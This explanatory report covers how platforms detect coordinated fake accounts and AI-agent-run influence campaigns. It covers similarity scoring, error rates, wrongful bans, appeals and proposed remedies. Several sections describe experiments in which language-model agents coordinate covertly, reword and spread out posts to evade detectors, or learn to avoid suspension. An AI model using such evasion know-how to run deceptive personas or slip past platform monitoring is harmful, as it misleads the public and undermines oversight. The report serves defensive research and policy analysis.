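Meta wrote in August that it had found the influence networks in its report through behavioral signals, technical evidence and analysis of the links between accounts. These methods work because accounts run by one operation tend to share traits that unrelated people's accounts rarely share. An operation can make one fake student in San Diego look normal, but it is much harder to make 35 such accounts look unrelated.

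### From sign-up to attribution

Detection starts when someone opens an account. If the registration looks unusual, the platform can refuse it or ask for more proof, such as a code sent to a phone or the solution to a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software). The NATO StratCom COE experiment on fake engagement also tested these checks in autumn 2025, using software to register accounts automatically (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once. X and Instagram typically demanded a CAPTCHA, while TikTok and YouTube did not. These checks do little about an account that someone else opened long ago and sold.

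Using an account leaves device and network traces. Two or three accounts on one phone are not unusual, but a handful of phones running thousands of accounts suggests a single operation. Meta found this pattern in a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that used AI-made images to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts' stated locations were in many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of the accounts. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. A shared internet address is weaker evidence than a shared device, because everyone in a university dormitory may use the same address.

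Timing can also connect accounts. The operators of a Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed dormant Pages simultaneously, just before launching their campaign. Unconnected Page owners would be very unlikely to do that. A burst of comments within a few minutes is more ambiguous, because a goal in a football match also produces one.

Investigators can then compare what the accounts post. The study *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) linked accounts by the users they reposted and by their hashtags, web links, wording and images. In one collection of posts, only reposts and wording connected any accounts strongly enough to pass the study's filter, and some of the connected accounts had posted the same text templates. The gift-card operators left a plainer clue by putting coded strings in their posts, which Meta believes they used to track their campaigns.

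Platforms can detect fake accounts by the posts they target, even when no two of their comments look alike. A language model can keep rewording a comment, but the comment still has to appear under the post that the operator wants to promote or attack. In the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, the "child" accounts kept returning to the posts of the same main accounts, as they were set up to do.

Some investigations start with a tip. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, a US organisation, gave Meta email addresses linked to fraud, and Meta used them to find more than 2,000 scam accounts. Reports from ordinary users are less dependable. People often dismiss a scammer's first post as harmless junk and don't report it. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

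A human investigator then has to decide what the similarities mean, because real campaign volunteers may post the same slogan at the same hour from the same office. Under Meta's rule, the investigator also needs evidence that the people behind the accounts are lying about who they are.

Attribution usually comes last and is often the least certain step. Investigators can be nearly sure that accounts are fake and still have to guess who ordered them. Login records may show where somebody worked but not who paid them, as with the freelancers in France and Spain whom Meta believes worked for Russians. Shared suppliers can help with attribution. For example, Meta found that Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, had outsourced work to the same contractor.

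### Scoring how alike two accounts are

Researchers have published much more than the platforms about how to find coordination. A simple version starts with a list of the posts that each account has commented on. For each pair of accounts, a program counts the posts that both commented on and divides by the number of different posts that either one commented on:

score = shared posts ÷ (first account's posts + second account's posts − shared posts)

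The subtraction keeps the program from counting shared posts twice. This measure is called Jaccard similarity, and *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists it among the common choices.

| Pair | Posts each account commented on | Posts in common | Different posts in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pair | 40 | 30 | 50 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
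| Ordinary pair | 40 | 2 | 78 | 2/78 = 0.03 |

The program links every pair of accounts that scores above a cut-off, then looks for dense clusters, which are groups where most accounts link to most of the others. One high-scoring pair might be a married couple with the same interests, but that doesn't explain a group of 20 accounts in which 150 of the 190 possible pairs score above 0.5.

The method assumes, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) spells out, that genuine users normally show some individuality in what they do online. That assumption can easily fail. Suppose a football club publishes 50 posts in a month, and two fans who don't know of each other each comment on 40 of them. They must have commented on at least 30 of the same posts, so they score at least 0.6, the same as the suspicious pair.

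#### Correcting for popular posts and busy accounts

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, October 2026) deals with this problem in two ways. It first gives more weight to rare items. If N accounts are in the data and n of them shared an item, its weight is ln(1 + N/n). Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared gets a weight of about 1.1, and a link that only five shared gets about 5.3. Two accounts that shared the rare link therefore count as more alike than two that shared the common one. The paper then compares the weighted lists using cosine similarity, another score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same items in the same proportions.

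They also estimate how similar the two accounts would look by chance. A program assigns items to accounts at random, keeping each account's activity the same and each item's popularity about the same. It makes 100,000 random comparisons for accounts as active as the real pair and counts how often they are at least as similar as that pair.

The same similarity score can mean different things depending on how active the accounts are. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. A match that close would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 percent of the time for the busier pair. The less active pair was probably coordinating, while the busier pair's score probably reflected how much they posted.

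Silva and colleagues repeated the calculation for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results so that several mild coincidences together could count as strong evidence. They tested eight versions of this method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. On average, the best version ranked a random account from an operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

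The average combines very different results. The figure was close to 100 percent for a Venezuelan operation and 97 percent for the Cuban one, but only 34 percent for one of the Iranian operations, where ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the fake ones. The method also left out about half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts because they had shared too few items that other accounts in the data also shared.

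#### What a dense cluster proves

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, also published in October, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied the last step, the search for clusters. They measured how closely in time two accounts acted, across 26 known operations and seven kinds of action, such as replying to the same post or using the same hashtag.

The researchers' programs found unusually dense groups in nearly all the data, whether or not those groups matched the operation. In six cases, under one definition of chance, the operation's signal was in theory too weak for any method to detect. The programs still found a significantly dense group in all six, but none of those groups matched the real operation better than a random selection would have. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts in the group their main method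 picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance.

In theory, combining four equally strong and independent kinds of evidence would halve the amount of coordination needed for detection. The gain in real data was smaller, partly because the typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action.

Researchers can also test only operations that have been caught, which biases their results. The simplest timing tests worked best on the 26 operations, which suggests that their operators had made little effort to match normal daily rhythms. Platforms may have caught them for that reason. If so, these results are weak evidence of how well the tests would work on more careful operators whom nobody has caught.

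Platforms should get better results than these studies because they can also see devices, logins and registration details. Even so, a cluster of accounts justifies an investigation but not a ban on everyone in it.

### Why rare fakes make mistakes costly

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of fake accounts it catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. A detector that flagged every account on Instagram would have perfect recall but very low precision.

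If 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, a detector with 83 percent recall catches 8,300 of them and misses 1,700. Its precision depends on how many of the 990,000 genuine accounts it flags by mistake. The share of fakes and the error rates below are assumptions and do not describe any real platform.

| Assumed share of genuine accounts flagged | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
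|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8,300 | 138,600 | About 6% |
| 1% | 8,300 | 9,900 | About 46% |
| 0.1% | 8,300 | 990 | About 89% |

At a 14 percent error rate, about 94 of every 100 accounts the detector flags belong to genuine users, so banning flagged accounts automatically would be seriously harmful. The detector could still be useful as a first filter, because it narrows a million accounts to 146,900 for closer checks.

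Precision depends heavily on how rare the fakes are. If half of the million accounts were fake, the detector with the 14 percent error rate would have a precision of about 86 percent. Test data often contain a far higher share of fakes than a platform does. In the data that Silva and colleagues scored, roughly half of the accounts belonged to operations. A detector that performs well on such data could be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a real social network.

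A platform can usually improve one number by letting the other get worse. Raising the cut-off for a suspicious pair from 0.6 to 0.8 would wrongly flag fewer football fans but miss more fakes. To improve both, the platform needs better evidence, such as device records, or people to check the flagged accounts.

Outsiders can rarely measure what share of its fake accounts a platform finds, because nobody has a full list of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues got around this by buying likes, comments and other engagement for their own test posts, so they knew that the 30,011 accounts that delivered it were fake. Five weeks later, 82 percent of these accounts were gone from X, 39 percent from Facebook, 22 percent from Instagram and 4 percent from TikTok. The average across the seven platforms in the test was 50.4 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024.

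TikTok removed only 4 percent of the fake accounts, although none of the purchased comments appeared in the same study's advertising test. A platform can apparently protect advertisements well while leaving most fake accounts in place. These were commercial spam accounts, which are probably easier to find than carefully written personas. The removal test also did not measure precision, because it did not count the genuine users whom the platforms removed in the same five weeks.

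### The Two Six study of X

Two Six Technologies, the US contractor that counted inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X, published both numbers for its own detector. Its staff combined expert judgment with machine learning and trained six models, one for each country in each year from 2024 to 2026, so they could compare years without relying on a detector built for an older style of account.

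The models looked for accounts that at least sometimes shared openly pro-Russia or pro-China material, did not disclose a government connection, and either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. Two Six Technologies' *Russian and Chinese malign influence actors are working smarter*, the fuller text of the study, reports average precision of 86 percent and recall of 83 percent. Every model had at least 79 percent precision and 77 percent recall.

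A precision of 86 percent means that 14 percent of the flagged accounts were genuine. That is different from flagging 14 percent of all genuine accounts, which would be far worse. In the example with a million accounts, a detector with 83 percent recall could reach 86 percent precision only if it flagged no more than about 1,350 genuine accounts, or 0.14 percent of them.

Both figures also depend on how Two Six decided which accounts were inauthentic. An outside firm normally has to judge this from public behaviour, without the device and login records that X holds.

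#### Fewer posts

The main finding was that the accounts posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The median for pro-Russia accounts fell from 121 posts a day to 53, a drop of 56 percent, although the source text gives it as 47 percent. The median for pro-China accounts fell from 45 to 17, a drop of 62 percent. Most of the decline came between 2025 and 2026.

The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. Two Six thinks better bot detection is probably pushing operators to imitate people. Alternatively, X may have removed the fastest posters first, which would make the remaining accounts slower on average even if no operator had changed anything.

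Two Six's conclusion that the number of accounts did not increase much is less secure for China than for Russia. It estimated the minimum number of accounts active in the first week of April each year:

| Accounts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russia | 11,359 | 6,635 | 9,375 |
| Pro-China | 5,181 | 5,835 | 9,465 |

The Russian count fell and then partly recovered, while the Chinese count rose by 62 percent in the last year. One week of data a year is weak evidence of a trend.

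#### What the study leaves out

Two Six found accounts through pro-Russia and pro-China hashtags, so its method misses what it calls deep cover accounts, which pose as citizens of another country and post only about that country's politics. The fake American accounts in Meta's Iranian case were much closer to this type, so a similar Russian or Chinese network could have been growing on X without changing the study's figures. The method also misses accounts that exist to spread a single story and most that only leave hostile comments.

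The firm sells this kind of analysis. It also advertises a product called Sentr, both for detecting hostile accounts and for spreading its customers' own influence campaigns. The study includes advice for military planners on using AI in psychological operations. A seller could publish a more alarming finding than a halving of posts, but a report of fewer and subtler accounts also helps the firm market its detection product.

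### When the banned user is genuine

Many people whom platforms ban by mistake never learn which signal was wrong. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a New York Times investigation published on 21 July. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

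More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Some of the wrongful bans did not come from a search for fake accounts. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, Meta deleted them over alleged child abuse material. An unusual login might have helped reveal that break-in, so better use of behavioral signals could protect some genuine users, though it could also put others at risk of a wrongful ban.

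Meta rejects the claim that AI has made its decisions worse. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new moderation tools made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10 percent more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times raised. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new system. In August, Meta said its wrong review decisions had fallen by more than 60 percent, according to Punjabi Jagran's Punjabi-language story *How AI is changing Meta content review system* (2026).

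None of these percentages measures how many genuine users still lose their accounts, though the improvements may well be real. If human reviewers had wrongly banned 1,000 people, a 13 percent improvement would leave 870 wrongly banned. Even a small error rate matters at Meta's scale. The company disables billions of accounts a year, according to Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. At an illustrative error rate of one in a thousand, each billion would include a million mistakes.

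#### The No Kings suspension

Behavioral signals can go wrong, as one did after the Times article on influence campaigns. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action that encouraged early voting. Organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes, and they could not get back into it for several hours (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

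Meta first blamed the No Kings Instagram suspension on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, said instead that a tool using the AI model Claude had read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. He wrote that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human browsing our systems" (quoted in Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). He apologised for the error.

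If Stone's second explanation is right, the detector correctly identified automation, and the mistake was taking the account offline because of it. A real organisation may use an AI tool to read posts about its protest, so automation alone does not show that an account is fake.

#### Appeals

A good appeals process can limit the harm from some of a detector's mistakes by letting people correct them early. In June, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time. It upheld the ban in a case concerning threats against a journalist, but had "due process concerns" about the wider system, according to Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026).

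McConnell wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that banned users often cannot appeal or find out how to. The Board wants platforms to name the broken rule, tell users whether AI took part in the decision, and let them explain themselves in writing. It also noted that Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its content rules, so Meta has few penalties between banning a user from live broadcasts and permanently removing the account.

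Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes between users and platforms, looked at 4,600 appeals from people who said that Meta had suspended them by mistake. Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100 of them, according to Melnychenko's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal*, which cites the BBC. The centre therefore had no evidence from Meta with which to check the other 4,500 or so bans, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

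Meanwhile, people are doing less of the checking. By June, Meta was giving roughly half of its review requests to large language models, and it aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of 2026, according to Wallace. But in October, after President Lula's campaign accused it of restricting his posts, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

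## What the case shows about detecting AI agents

On 27 August Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors", and that its behavioral detection methods still worked against operations that used AI. Three weeks later, the Times reported that agents had handled every stage of several campaigns. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a few early campaigns don't amount to extensive use. But outsiders can't easily judge whether detection works as well as Meta believes, because they see only the networks that somebody caught.

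### How both accounts could be true

Press accounts of the Times article describe hundreds of agents and thousands of fake accounts, while Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in one quarter. Even if every detail in the Times article is correct, Meta could reasonably say that it had not seen agents used extensively.

Meta and the Times may also mean different things by "agent". Meta's definition of agentic AI includes "adapting to feedback autonomously". In The Jerusalem Post's account of the Times article, an agent only has to operate software and complete tasks without constant prompting. A program that logs in to 50 accounts to comment on election posts, and carries on the same way after Instagram deletes half of the accounts, would fit that description but might not fit Meta's.

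*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. IntelEye's agents worked on four platforms, but the coverage doesn't show that they remembered earlier conversations or changed tactics when their comments failed.

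*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring such properties by degree instead of classifying each campaign as a swarm or not. Investigators could check whether people edit the AI's messages, whether accounts share templates, and how the division of labour changes after a platform removes accounts. The coverage of the four campaigns includes almost none of this information, so outsiders can't test a claim like "nearly the entire process".

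Some of the activity may also have come too late for Meta's report or taken place mainly on other platforms. US agencies may have found the agents' software on an operator's server, which Meta can't see. But Meta can detect some automation, as its suspension of the No Kings account showed. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites research in which agents still failed when a site required a realistic interface and a valid record of actions. But he also cites an adaptive puzzle-solving program that recovered from each new defence within months.

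The difference in scale is enough to reconcile the general claims, but it doesn't show whether agents ran the Iranian accounts, because Meta reported only AI-generated content.

### A shortened quotation

The Jerusalem Post made the two accounts seem closer than they are by shortening a quotation from Meta's report. It wrote that AI is now part of systems that distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but left out the next words, "per unit of output".

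Those four words change the meaning. Someone who supervises software for eight hours a day while it posts 10,000 comments spends less than three seconds on each comment, but is still working full time. Meta's wording fits a campaign with a busy human operator, while the shortened version could describe one that runs almost by itself.

Meta wrote that the developments "suggest a transition" towards AI as infrastructure, and that operators were "experimenting" with tools to automate their work, but The Jerusalem Post presented the change as complete.

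### Meta's case for behavioral detection

Meta argues that AI can improve what a network posts, but that its operator must still obtain accounts, connect them to the internet and point them at the same targets. Meta calls the resulting signals "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

The operators of a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for websites that posed as local news outlets, and invented journalists to go with them. Writing unique articles did not hide how the network's accounts spread them. One cluster of accounts posted identical narratives within a very short time, which suggested that a script was running them. Meta removed 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts.

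Meta found an Iranian network aimed at five African countries even though its operators had taken better precautions, using proxies and clean devices to reduce the technical overlaps between accounts. Meta didn't say which signal it used to find them.

The fraud cases in the same report also support the argument. Dormant accounts have no posts for a content filter to analyze, and fake charity pages asked for donations without posting a link that a scanner could check. Meta says coordination patterns, structural anomalies and information from partners exposed these operations.

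Meta also argues that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation, much as they do in ordinary companies that adopt AI. IntelEye's weak results fit that view, but one unsuccessful test is limited evidence.

The two campaigns that the coverage describes in any detail give some further support to Meta's position. Meta removed the Iranian network that closely matches the Times's description, and it says it removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye. If agents did run both campaigns, Meta was able to find at least some agent-run accounts.

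Meta wrote that defenders' current lead is "likely not indefinite", and that scale and speed of adaptation may soon matter more than the quality of the content. According to Axios, the company is investing in AI that helps it find inauthentic accounts and remove them faster.

### The networks nobody caught

Meta's evidence comes from networks it caught, which is the main weakness in its case. Suppose 20 networks are active on Instagram, ten crude and ten careful, and Meta's behavioral methods catch nine of the crude networks and one of the careful ones. Its next report would describe ten networks, all found through behavioral methods and nearly all crude. Readers might conclude that the methods work well and that careful operators are rare, even though nine of the ten careful networks would still be running.

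Tests on accounts that platforms have already removed are also biased. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes such data as incomplete and "biased towards what platforms already detect".

Meta acknowledges that false accounts remain on its platforms, but its estimates are too broad to show whether agent-run networks are spreading. Porcelli cites the company's estimates that about 10 percent of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4 percent are false ones. At that rate, there would be 40 million false accounts for every billion users. Most probably have nothing to do with influence operations, and 1,000 agent-run accounts would make up only 0.0025 percent of those 40 million.

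IntelEye could provide much better evidence by giving the platforms and independent researchers a list of the 10,000 accounts it bought, with the dates when its agents took control. Both could then calculate how many of the accounts each platform had caught and how quickly. Researchers rarely get a set of accounts that they know for certain are run by agents. The results would cover only one company's agents. Sharing the list would fit the purpose Sellek gave for the test, which was to improve detection.

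### What 79,400 followers can show

Meta detected and removed the Iranian accounts, but only after they had built an audience of about 79,400 followers. Meta hasn't published when the accounts opened, so outsiders can't tell whether it took weeks or years to find them.

The follower count doesn't measure persuasion, since people may follow a meme page because it is funny or because they already agree with it. Some of the followers may also have been fake.

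An influence campaign can produce a lot of content with little effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and they think AI could overcome some of the limits on human operators.

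Simulations can produce much larger effects. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of "against" positions by 12.5 percent in a debate on abortion and 33.2 percent in one on capitalism. But the audience also consisted of language models, and their changed answers are weak evidence of how voters would react. In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, and they state that their measure of influence does not estimate real-world persuasion.

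### What agents can and can't hide

Kyle Crichton, the Georgetown researcher who spoke to the Times, is probably right that an agent can blend in. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* cites research in which people recognised AI-written text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. A single comment from the supposed student in San Diego may contain no useful clue that an AI wrote it.

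AI agents mainly weaken detection methods that look for signs of simple automation. Older bots often repeated the same sentences on a fixed schedule, whereas an agent can write a new comment each time, use local slang, and post at irregular hours. Sign-up puzzles have also become less effective. Porcelli cites a program that solves every challenge in one common type of CAPTCHA in no more attempts than a person needs.

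Other signals remain because they come from running a network:

- **Infrastructure.** Operators can disguise where their accounts come from, as one Russian network did by registering with phone numbers that matched its personas' supposed locations. But each disguise costs money or time.
- **Shared goals.** However varied their comments, agents in one campaign still have to promote or attack the same people.
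- **Account origins.** An agent that takes over a bought account can't change how the seller registered it.

Operators can weaken even these signals by using fewer accounts and more suppliers and by posting less often, but this makes the campaign smaller or slower. With 35 accounts, Iran might not have lost much by doing this.

### Three experiments

#### Agents that coordinate without orders

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten campaigned for a political candidate and promoted a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users. The researchers ran each version of the simulation for 50 rounds and repeated it three times.

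In the simplest version, the ten campaign agents knew the goal but not who their teammates were. In another, they knew both. In the most organised version, they met every five rounds to review results and suggest tactics, and a separate agent turned their suggestions into a joint strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
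| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of the posts they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Giving agents a list of their teammates was almost as effective as having them meet regularly. One agent explained that it reposted a message because it supported a teammate. This suggests one way the agents in the Times article could have coordinated, which the coverage doesn't explain. An operator may only need to give each agent the same goal and a list of friendly accounts, so investigators might not find the agents regularly sending each other orders.

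The agents still left a pattern that a platform could look for. They reposted one another heavily, and what they reposted overlapped about three times as much as what ordinary agents reposted. However, nobody had told them to avoid detection. A careful operator could tell them to repost one another less often, but would lose some of the benefit of having a team.

#### Hidden campaigns in real Telegram data

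Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detection more directly. They collected the 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted over six months, about a fifth of which concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then inserted invented campaigns into a copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake and nothing they wrote appeared on Telegram.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. The researchers tried 20 combinations of style, timing and size, with three versions of each.

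The scores below show how often a detector ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Where it does well | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Perfect when the channels copy one another | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the story |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
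| The same link within an hour | Perfect when the posts share a link | No useful information without a link |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories without them |
| Similar meaning, even across languages | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

An operator can defeat the three simplest detectors by rewording posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link. With a language model, this takes almost no extra work. Comparing the meaning of posts was much more robust and caught campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

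The scores overstate how easily the quiet campaigns could be detected. For campaigns at one post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would typically have found one campaign channel or none. Real channels that relayed the same news agencies often looked more coordinated than the campaign.

Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the fake channels but also flag more real ones. When the detector was set to find eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, it also flagged 16.6 percent of the 195 real channels, which is about 32 mistakes and a precision of roughly 20 percent. It wrongly flagged 27 percent of the real channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a platform that used such a detector for automatic bans could silence one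 political community far more than another.

The researchers also tested campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. In the simulation, the meaning-based detector scored only about 0.6 against the kind of campaign it had caught perfectly in the real data. The ordinary channels' posts were so alike that they already looked coordinated. The campaign channels also had more cover posts, which may have contributed to the lower score. If more real people use AI to write their posts, those posts could become more alike and make real campaigns harder to detect.

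Ordinary channels in the simulation sometimes repeated a campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector then flagged some of them as part of the campaign. On a real platform, this would mean banning people the campaign had fooled.

These results probably understate what Meta could do, because the detectors used only public posts, without device or login records. The campaign channels were new, but an operator could use older ones. The researchers fixed the timing and number of campaign posts in advance, so the experiment tested AI-written campaigns more than agents that respond to a platform's defences.

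#### Bots that learn to avoid suspension

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts that did respond. It used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The organisers recruited 225 people in the United States, and 86 of them actively took part.

Four campaigns each controlled 20 bots, starting with five active and keeping 15 in reserve to replace any that a detector suspended. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, chose when each bot should post, follow, like or do nothing. In training, it earned rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and lost points when the detector suspended an account.

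Participants reported accounts they suspected of being AI agents, but did not learn whether they were right. Combining their reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone. This suggests that platforms lose useful evidence when they ignore user reports.

Native English speakers' reports were much more accurate than other participants', scoring 0.516 against 0.153 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that familiarity with American political topics explains part of the difference. A platform may therefore need local reviewers for each country, because people who can spot an account posing as American may do badly with one posing as Azerbaijani.

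These bots did not use a language model to choose their actions, so the experiment is only a partial guide to agents built on DeepSeek. The differences between groups are also uncertain because the experiment had only 86 active participants.

### Proposed remedies

#### Proof that a person is behind an account

A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a real person, without learning who that person is. In Porcelli's design, a person shows a government-issued digital identity to a trusted service once. The service issues a limited number of anonymous digital tokens, and the person's browser uses up one when a website asks for proof. The website can check that the token is valid but can't see the person's name or link the visit to the person's visits to other sites.

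Porcelli wrote the design for websites in general, but a social network could apply the same limit to accounts. If each person could have only one account per platform, IntelEye would have needed up to 1,000 people to lend their identities. Repeated checks would also make bought accounts less useful, since the buyer would need a new proof once the seller's proof expired.

The main objection is that such a system would shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Anonymous tokens would partly meet that need for anonymity, but only for people willing to show an identity document to the service that issues the tokens. Iris-scanning systems don't require documents, but people must hand over biometric data to use them. World, the largest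 of these systems that Porcelli describes, has verified about 18 million people by its own count, far fewer than use Facebook.

People can also rent out their proof, as participants did with their keys in Idena, an earlier system that tested whether users were human. Porcelli's design allows a person to let a program act for them, because it aims only to exclude programs that nobody vouches for. A proof would show that somebody had vouched for the San Diego student's account, but not that the student existed or wrote the posts.

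This makes the remedy work much better against large networks than small ones. The Iranian network Meta removed had 31 Instagram accounts, and a state could probably find 31 people to lend their identities. A government might also issue identity documents to invented people, so platforms would have to decide which governments to trust.

#### Action against the sellers

Schroeder and colleagues also want governments and platforms to disrupt the market for manipulation. This could have directly affected IntelEye, which depended on bought accounts. Meta's removal of 575,000 stored accounts in Pakistan shows that a platform can sometimes remove such accounts before buyers use them. But sellers can move to another country or start again under another name.

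#### Continuous detection with public audits

Platforms already run automated detection, but Schroeder and colleagues propose legally requiring them to monitor continuously for coordinated behavior, with audits to check compliance. Under their proposal, platforms that refuse could lose access to app stores or advertising markets. They argue that voluntary measures may fail because fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

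A legal duty would give governments power over speech. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could enforce a badly written rule selectively against platforms they dislike. The duty could also encourage platforms to lower their cut-offs for banning accounts and so ban more genuine activists, since real protests often produce the same bursts of similar posts as influence campaigns. Audits should therefore measure wrongful bans as well as the fake accounts that platforms miss.

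Users could also see warning labels on posts that a detector flags as likely to come from a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues call these labels "AI shields". But a swarm could file false reports against its opponents and vouch for its own posts, so the labels might help the swarm's operator.

#### Access for outside researchers

Access to platform data would help most with the problem of undetected networks. Olejnik and colleagues write that researchers, journalists and civil-society groups often can't see how a campaign develops across platforms or over time, because companies restrict their data. With better access, independent teams could search for networks that a platform had missed and estimate how many remain.

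Privacy is the strongest argument against platforms sharing their account records. The most useful records, such as those of devices, logins and connections between accounts, are also among the most sensitive, and most belong to genuine users. Removing names would not fully protect someone whose contacts and habits reveal who they are. Campaign operators could also exploit a detailed public account of how a platform finds them.

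Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting vetted researchers work in restricted environments. A platform could keep the records on its own systems, let an approved team run its analysis there, and release only totals. The team could report finding, say, 12 networks the platform had missed, without revealing anyone's login history. But the platform would still control which records the team could use, so an outside auditor would need the right to check that the platform had not left any out.
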